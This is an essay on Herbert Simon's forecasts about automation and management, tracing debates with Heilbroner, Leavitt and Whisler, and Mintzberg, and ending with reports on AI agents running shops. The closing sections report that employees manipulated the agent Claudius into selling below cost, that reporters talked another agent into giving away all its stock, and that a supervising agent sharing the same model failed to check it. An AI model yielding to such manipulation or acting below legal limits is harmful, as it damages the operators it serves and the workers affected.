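Simon replied that May in The New York Review of Books. He agreed that technology had displaced workers from farms and factories, but said it had not displaced them from the labor market as a whole. After half a century of rapid technical progress, unemployment was below 4%. He concluded that economic institutions, not technology, determine the level of employment. He had "great respect for the ability of human beings" to find reasonable ways of spending the $112,000, given a little warning. He argued that the real problems of his generation and the next would be problems of scarcity.

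Simon returned to the subject in *The Automation Bogy*, published in Dissent, where he made fun of critics who predicted both that people would have to eat until they vomited and that they would be jobless and unable to buy food. He had a point, since a glut of goods and a shortage of income are different problems, but a country can have both if machines produce plenty and most people have no share in it.

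Heilbroner had a better argument than the demand ceiling, and he put it more clearly in his answer to Simon in the same issue of The New York Review of Books. He argued that displaced workers had moved into services because richer customers wanted more services and because labor-saving machines had been slow to enter that part of the economy. He expected machines to enter it next, and he doubted that the market would then find enough work for everyone. The remaining options would be public jobs, shorter hours and earlier retirement. He placed the demand ceiling 50 to 75 years ahead, which meant 2016 at the earliest.

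Heilbroner had reviewed Robert Theobald's book alongside Simon's. Theobald wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. Heilbroner accepted that for the distant future, but for the time being he wanted it only for the poor. Theobald (1966) complained that Heilbroner was straddling two positions.

By 1985 the evidence clearly favored Simon. Service employment was still growing, and demand showed no sign of reaching a limit. But comparative advantage does not fully answer Heilbroner's point about services. If machines become cheap in services too, people may be able to keep their jobs only by accepting lower pay, like the stenographers competing with a $20 computer.

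Simon's own income forecast was too high. In his reply he predicted an average of $14,000 for 1986, or about $47,000 in 1986 dollars. The average family actually received about $35,000, a quarter less, even though many more wives had paid jobs by then. Levy and Murnane also describe a widening pay gap between more and less educated workers. In 1979 a thirty-year-old man with a bachelor's degree earned 17% more on average than one with only a high school diploma, and by about 2003 the difference was over 50%. They argue that workers without the right skills were dropping out of clerical and blue-collar jobs and competing for unskilled work at falling wages.

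## The forecast for managers and their decisions

Simon expected computers to take over management decisions roughly in order of difficulty. The abstract of his 1959 RAND paper with Newell describes automation spreading from repetitive clerical work to decisions that people could state in numbers, then to routine engineering design, and then to problems that call for discovery. Operations research would handle the well-structured decisions, and heuristic programs would later handle the less routine ones.

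Managers would still have work. In *The New Science of Management Decision*, Simon compared an organization to a three-layer cake. The bottom layer is the physical work of making and shipping things. The middle layer is the programmed decisions that run this work from day to day, and the top layer is the nonprogrammed decisions by which managers design the whole system and change it when it stops working. As machines took over the lower layers, managers would spend more of their time on the top one. Langlois finds the same idea in the corporation essay, which describes bosses as a kind of maintenance worker who plan for and handle non-routine work, and top managers as designers of organizations. Simon also expected less supervision to be needed, since a foreman has few people to watch once machines do the work.

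### Investments for the computer, grievances for the executive

On page 25 of the essay, Simon applied comparative advantage to executives. He supposed that computers were 100 times faster than executives at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances. As with the bookkeepers and stenographers, firms would then use computers for investment decisions, where their advantage was larger, and leave grievances to executives. They would do so even though most executives would consider investment the more important job.

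Simon added an important condition in parentheses, "the quality of the decisions being held constant". Quality is harder to judge in management than in bookkeeping, where anyone can check the sums. A firm may wait ten years to learn whether a new factory was a good investment, so it can't easily tell whether a fast decision is as good as a slow one.

The example fits awkwardly with Simon's forecast. In *The Shape of Automation*, he expected managers to deal more with well-structured systems, diagnosing their faults analytically, and less with people they had to persuade and cajole. The example and the forecast are compatible if a firm with fewer workers has fewer grievances and a person still handles those that remain. But someone who read only the example might think Simon expected managers to become personnel specialists, which was nearly the opposite of his view.

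### How a reorder became a program

A storekeeper who reorders by judgment looks at the shelf, remembers that the supplier was slow last winter, and orders what seems right. A firm can replace this judgment with a rule once it knows a few numbers.

Suppose it sells 1,000 pumps a year, each order costs $20 in paperwork, and keeping one pump in stock for a year costs $4. Large orders save paperwork but fill the warehouse. The combined cost is lowest when the size of each order is

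√(2 × yearly sales × cost per order ÷ yearly cost of storing one pump) = √(2 × 1,000 × 20 ÷ 4) = 100 pumps.

The engineer Ford Harris published this formula in 1913, long before computers. A second rule determines when to order. If delivery takes two weeks, the firm will sell about 40 pumps while it waits, so it reorders when stock falls to 40 plus a reserve of perhaps 15.

A clerk can apply both rules with a card file, and by the mid-1960s a computer at the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse was applying them. Klahr and Leavitt describe the system in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, written in 1966. More than 100 sales offices could send in orders by teletype. For each order, the program found the goods at the warehouse nearest the customer, sent that warehouse the labels and packing lists, calculated the price and tax, printed the invoice and updated the stock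 record. If stock had fallen to the reorder point, a formula set the amount to buy. On average, the computer began sending shipping instructions less than three seconds after it had the complete order. It replaced clerks, inventory controllers and some of their supervisors.

People still had to decide which products to stock, how large a reserve to keep, and what to do if the supplier's workers went on strike. Deciding where to put the warehouses is harder still, because a company with 50 possible sites has more than a quadrillion combinations. In 1963 Alfred Kuehn of Carnegie Tech and Michael Hamburger published a heuristic program for this problem. It added one warehouse at a time, always the one that saved the most money, until no further site would save any. Then it checked whether closing or moving any of them would save more. Simon expected programs like this to take over the less routine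 decisions, but Klahr and Leavitt found them only beginning to appear in industry.

### Leavitt and Whisler on middle management

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published the best-known forecast of what computers would do to managers, "Management in the 1980's", in the Harvard Business Review in 1958, two years before Simon's forecast. Leavitt soon became Simon's colleague at Carnegie Tech, and Whisler was at the University of Chicago. They used the new term "information technology" for computers, mathematical methods of decision-making, and programs they expected would one day simulate higher-order thinking.

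Leavitt and Whisler reasoned from what had happened in factories, where industrial engineers had taken the planning of work away from workers early in the twentieth century. They expected computers to let specialists and top executives take planning away from middle managers, the people between first-line supervisors and the top. Many middle jobs would become more routine and lose pay and status, while a few would move up into top management. They pictured the new organization chart as a football balanced on the point of a church bell. They also expected large companies, which had been giving their divisions more independence, to centralize again.

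Simon agreed with Leavitt and Whisler that programs would take over routine decisions, that planning would become a larger part of top managers' work, and that automation would shift the balance toward centralization. But he divided the work by type of task, while they divided it largely by rank. By Simon's reasoning, a middle manager who deals with breakdowns is fairly safe from automation, and a top executive's investment decisions may be as exposed to it as a stock controller's reorders.

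Leavitt was less gloomy about managers in a talk to training directors, *The Manager Of Tomorrow* (Leavitt, 1963). He expected all line managers to become "eggheads" who relied more on analysis and less on experience. With more information in central places, they would make fewer but bigger decisions. They would also find out sooner whether they had been right. Leavitt observed that in marketing and advertising, usually nobody could tell whether a decision had been right, which had slowed managers' learning but also protected them from blame.

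### The check in 1966

Leavitt returned to the forecast in the 1966 paper with David Klahr, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Tech. They admitted to some defensiveness "on the part of one author" and pointed out that 1966 was not yet 1986. They found that computers had affected many routine lower-level jobs but hardly touched the work of top managers. The effect on middle managers was unclear, but they "have not been swept away". Companies were centralizing information more than decisions. Some used a central store of data to make decisions at headquarters, while others let people at every level draw on it and make as many decisions as before, or more.

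They explained this by the kinds of programs firms had, most of which did arithmetic or operations research. They expected heuristic programs to spread within a few years, but conceded that their predictions closely resembled what Simon and Newell had said eight years earlier, when computers were supposedly about to reach "the very core of managerial activity".

Klahr and Leavitt explained why that core was difficult. Top managers often have more trouble identifying a problem than solving it, and they may not know when they have solved it. The heuristic programs of 1966 didn't detect other problems while working on one, and a program that scheduled a workshop didn't account for things that a good foreman would attend to. These are good reasons to expect slow progress, but Klahr and Leavitt still thought programs that could replace higher managers were close to technically feasible.

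### What firms had automated by 1985

Factories had automated much of their planning by then. Thousands of American manufacturers used material requirements planning, in which a computer starts from the number of finished products planned for shipment each week. It calculates how many of each part those products require, subtracts the parts in stock, and counts back from the due date to find when to order the rest. In a survey that Roger Schroeder and colleagues published in 1981, companies estimated that they turned over their inventory 4.3 times a year, up from 3.2 before they adopted the method. Programs had also reduced the exceptions that people had to handle, but companies still employed an average of between six and seven expediters to chase late parts, down from about ten.

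Some operations research reached higher levels of management. In the mid-1980s the oil company Citgo used mathematical models to recommend how much fuel to buy, hold and ship to each terminal, and at what price to sell it. Its managers reported cutting inventory by about $116 million. They still reviewed the recommendations and decided what to do.

Lenders had come to base many consumer credit decisions on a score. A scoring system gives an applicant points for facts such as years in the present job and compares the total with a cutoff. Statisticians set the points from records of earlier borrowers who had repaid or defaulted. Fair, Isaac and Company sold its first such system in 1958, and by the late 1970s federal rules defined which systems counted as statistically sound. Loan officers generally still decided borderline cases. American Express was developing an expert system to assess card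 purchases that its statistical checks could not settle, but did not use it regularly until after 1985.

The most famous expert system in business came from Simon's university. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon built XCON for Digital Equipment, which sold its VAX computers as collections of parts that differed with every order. Salespeople often left out a cable or a cabinet. XCON applied if-then rules to add what was missing and work out where each part should go. Digital began using it in 1980. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy, and the company estimated the savings at $25 million a year.

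XCON replaced skilled technicians who used to check orders, but no managers. By 1987 it had more than 6,000 rules, and Digital's staff changed about half of them every year as new products came out. Simon had expected people to move into this sort of design and maintenance work. But like the diagnostic program Caduceus, XCON could do only one job.

Executives continued to make most investment decisions, the task Simon assigned to the computer in his example. By 1985 an analyst with a spreadsheet could calculate the return on a proposed factory in seconds and recalculate it for a dozen sales forecasts. People still supplied the forecasts and chose whether to build.

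### What happened to middle managers

In 1984 the sociologists Paul Attewell and James Rule reviewed the research in "Computing and Organizations" and found the evidence fragmentary and contradictory. Whisler's own study of insurance companies, published in 1970, had found fewer levels of management and more central control after computers arrived. But in 1976 Peter Blau and colleagues found that New Jersey factories with their own computers tended to leave more decisions to the plant manager. Attewell and Rule doubted that computers had a single effect, since firms can use the same machine in different ways.

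Then large companies began cutting middle managers. In the Harvard Business Review in 1988, Lynda Applegate, James Cash and Quinn Mills wrote that Leavitt and Whisler's predictions, which had met strong criticism for years, no longer seemed farfetched. But they disagreed with what the 1958 article said about centralization. They argued that, with good enough information, top executives could keep watch over a company while local managers made more of the decisions.

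The timing fits Leavitt and Whisler's forecast, but it doesn't establish that computers caused the cuts. Takeover threats and foreign competition gave companies other reasons to save on salaries, and managers' share of all jobs was slightly higher in 1982 than in 1960. Rockart and Short (1988), in *Information Technology and the New Organization*, wrote that the effect of computers on organizations still puzzled academics and managers. Alain Pinsonneault and Kenneth Kraemer returned to the question in *Middle Management Downsizing* (1997). Nearly all the Fortune 1000 companies said they had downsized since the early 1980s, and many people blamed computers, although earlier research had linked computers to more middle managers. In Pinsonneault and Kraemer's study of American city governments, computing was associated with fewer middle managers where top managers controlled both the computers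 and the organization's other decisions, and with more where control was decentralized.

Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) traces the same process further back. In a passage that Langlois quotes, she argues that middle management began when executives "carved out" the parts of their work that they could systematize and passed them down. Clerical work began in the same way, and computers could then take over the parts that were easiest to systematize. But Zuboff also saw computers move information downward. At one paper mill, a new system showed operators what their choices cost as they made them. The operators used it to save money, and their managers began to wonder what was left for managers to do. Leavitt and Whisler had not considered that middle managers might lose decisions to the people below them.

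### Mintzberg's objection about intuition

Henry Mintzberg of McGill University had a different reason to doubt that programs would reach the core of management. For a book published in 1973, he followed five chief executives for a week each. Half of their activities lasted less than nine minutes, and they much preferred talk to written reports. A program can use only what someone has recorded, and these executives relied on gossip, tone of voice and impressions that nobody wrote down. Mintzberg thought they combined such information by intuition, which he considered distinct from analysis and which they could not explain even to themselves. After exchanging letters with Simon, he began to challenge Simon's view of intuition in print with a *Review of the "New Science of Management Decision"* (Mintzberg, 1977).

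Simon gave his fullest answer for managers in a 1987 article, "Making Management Decisions". He described intuition as analysis "frozen into habit", the same recognition of stored patterns that he had found in chess masters. His best evidence from business was an experiment by R. Bhaskar, who asked students and experienced businessmen to think aloud while they analyzed a company's problems. The two groups produced similar final analyses, but the businessmen picked out the key features almost at once, while the students reached them slowly by explicit reasoning.

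The experiment supports Simon's account of how intuition works, at least for a problem already written up as a case. It doesn't answer Mintzberg's point about information, because the participants were given the facts, while managers in a real firm have to get them, largely from other people. John Kotter, who studied 15 general managers for a 1982 book, found that they spent about three-quarters of their working time with others, much of it persuading them. This finding gives little support to Simon's forecast that managers would do less persuading and cajoling, though Kotter studied only senior people.

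### AI agents as shopkeepers

Since 2025, researchers have been able to test whether a program can manage a whole, very small business. In Vending-Bench, a simulation created by the San Francisco startup Andon Labs, an AI agent starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, set prices and keep a vending machine stocked. In the first results, from February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, and the one person who tried it finished with $844. But even the best models had runs that collapsed, often after the agent misread a delivery date. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 on a second version, which covers a simulated year. Andon estimated that a good strategy would earn more than $60,000.

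Running a shop for real customers is harder. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's offices that an agent named Claudius ran with Andon's help. In its first months Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. With newer models and better tools, it became good at finding products, setting profitable prices, and completing sales. By the end of the second phase, in December 2025, it had few unprofitable weeks. One of the staff's most effective changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure of checking costs and delivery times before it quoted a price, which in Simon's terms turned a nonprogrammed decision into a programmed one.

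Claudius handled unusual situations badly. It was ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that person as a guard for less than the minimum wage. Anthropic also gave it a supervisor, a second agent named Seymour Cash, to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable in spite of Cash. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Cash had many of the weaknesses it was meant to correct. When Wall Street Journal reporters took over testing, they got a vending-machine agent to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run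 Store* (2026).

In April 2026 Andon opened a store in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna, with a three-year lease and $100,000. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hours, and hired the staff. By August the store had made sales but no profit. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the store beyond marketing for Andon. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports a better start for a Stockholm café that Andon gave to another agent, but it covers only the first two weeks, when novelty may have brought people in. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much weaker model than those available by the end of the year, so a new trial might go better.

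Luna had difficulty managing people, though it wasn't harsh. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, a known weakness of long-running agents. Anthropic had given Claudius note-taking tools because its shop's full history was more than the model could process at once. Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing more until Andon's staff told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. It then recommended dismissal, which Andon's staff reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner.
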